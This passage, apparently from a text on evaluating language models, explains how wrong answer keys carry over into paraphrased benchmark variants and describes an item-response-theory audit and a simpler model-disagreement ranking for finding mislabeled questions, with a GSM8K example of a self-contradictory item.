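A variant inherits its answer key from the original question. If the key for the Marie Curie item were "Paris", a model that correctly answered "Warsaw" every time would be marked wrong on every variant. Its observed θ would be 0, even though its paraphrastic consistency would be perfect. All the variants share the error, which is the most extreme form of clustering, so testing more of them neither worsens nor reveals it. Comparing the variants with the original doesn't reveal it either, since they may all be perfect paraphrases.

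Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found such errors in benchmarks built from older ones. Mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had passed into later benchmarks unchanged, sometimes across many generated variants. To find them, Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. For each question, they modelled the chance that a model agrees with the key as

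P(agree) = c + (d − c) / [1 + exp(−a(m − b))],

where m is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the chance that a very weak model agrees and d is the chance that a very strong one does. They fitted the curve with d = 1, so that agreement rises with ability, and again with d = 0, so that it falls. If the second curve fits better, the stronger models are rejecting the key, which is probably wrong.

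Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgements of several strong models. An evaluator with fewer models can use a simpler method, which ranks questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key. Of the top 200 questions in that ranking, 91.5% had wrong keys. Both methods can miss an error that the models have learned. One model trained to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had seen the benchmark data in training.

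A faulty original question can also make a model look unstable. In a GSM8K problem that Vendrow and colleagues found, a farmer has ten stalls of 20 cows each, then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". Eight stalls would hold 192 cows if the new cows are split among ten stalls, but 176 if they are split among twenty. One paraphrase might silently correct the number to ten, while another keeps the contradiction. A model could then reasonably answer the two differently. Evaluators should check the original questions and their keys before generating variants, so that one correction fixes the whole perturbation set.
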